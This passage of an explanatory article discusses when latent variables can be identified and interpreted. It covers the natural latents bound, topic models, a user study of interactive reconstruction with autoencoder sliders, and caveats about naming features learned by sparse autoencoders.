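where ε_med measures how far Bob's latent variable is from satisfying mediation. The other term, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about Alice's that remains after seeing only one piece of data.

With one noisy report in each piece, ε_red is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.94 bits. The match result contains only one bit, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. If each piece contained five independent reports, ε_red would fall to 0.04 bits and the bound to 0.09 bits. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into two large batches. Their bound also gets worse as the number of separate pieces grows.

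Topics in long documents may come close to meeting the conditions. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the two halves of an article are independent given the topics and the article's mixture. Either half of a long article is usually enough to tell whether baseball makes up more than half of the mixture, unless its share is close to 50%. Another model that makes the same predictions and accounts for everything the two halves share should therefore also determine the answer, whatever its latent variables are.

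The theorem leaves several practical problems unsolved. Two real models rarely make identical predictions, and their users must agree on how to divide the data. Nobody knows whether people's concepts satisfy mediation. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people must still find out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard.

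### Can people work out what the latents do?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn to use a model's latent variables without being told what they mean. Participants saw two images generated by the model and a slider for each latent variable. They had to move the sliders until the first image matched the second closely enough. They could skip a question after about 30 seconds of trying, or 45 seconds for handwritten digits.

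The researchers first used data with five known factors. One dataset contained simple shapes, and the other contained curves of the form

z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. The table shows the average share of questions they completed.

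| Data | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

The ranking matches the models' disentanglement scores. A more conventional test, in which people looked at example images and guessed whether a latent variable was low, medium or high, was much worse at telling the models apart. In one version using the curves, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Interviews suggested that they were matching pictures without trying to understand the model.

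Even the true factors can be impossible to recover from a single example. If the wave's height (z₃) is zero, its frequency (z₄) and starting point (z₅) have no effect on the curve. Participants found changes in frequency hard to see when the wave was small.

The researchers also tested five models on handwritten digits, where the true factors are unknown, with 15 people per model. People completed 38% of questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the variational autoencoder, 51% with InfoGAN, 62% with a model trained to make its latent variables independent, and 73% with a version of that model that also learned from digit labels. Extra information about the data helped, as it did with iVAE, but here the researchers used the labels to directly train one of the controls to set the digit.

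People can complete the task by trial and error, so success doesn't prove understanding. But in a separate study, ten students thought aloud as they worked, and those who understood a slider knew in advance which way to move it. Eight of the ten complained that the computer's measure of similarity didn't match their own. The digit results excluded anyone who solved no questions, and this removed many more people with the hardest model, so the autoencoder's results probably look better than they should. The researchers also warn that the task may become overwhelming with dozens of sliders, so it wouldn't transfer easily to a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features.

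### Recovering a latent variable and naming it

The students could label each slider. For the model trained with digit labels, several students chose similar names, such as "width" and "Wide" for the same slider. For one slider of the model trained only for independence, the labels included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1". One student felt they understood some of that model's sliders physically but couldn't express them: "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it".

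Identifiability doesn't guarantee that a latent variable has a short description. ICA may recover the same source in every run, up to its sign and position in the list, but the source is only a series of numbers. If it combines slant, width and pressure in a way that no common word covers, people could still recognise it, use it consistently, and describe it with examples, a formula or a new word.

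Conversely, someone can describe a latent variable faithfully even if it isn't identifiable. The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations had no counterpart in the second autoencoder, yet its description predicted well which texts activated it in the first. An engineer debugging a system built on the first autoencoder can use that description, but a linguist studying how language models in general represent legal citations would first need to find the feature, or something that translates into it, in other runs.

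Anyone who publishes a description of such a feature, or of a recommender factor that rotation could change, should say which trained model it refers to, because retraining on the same data could make the description wrong.
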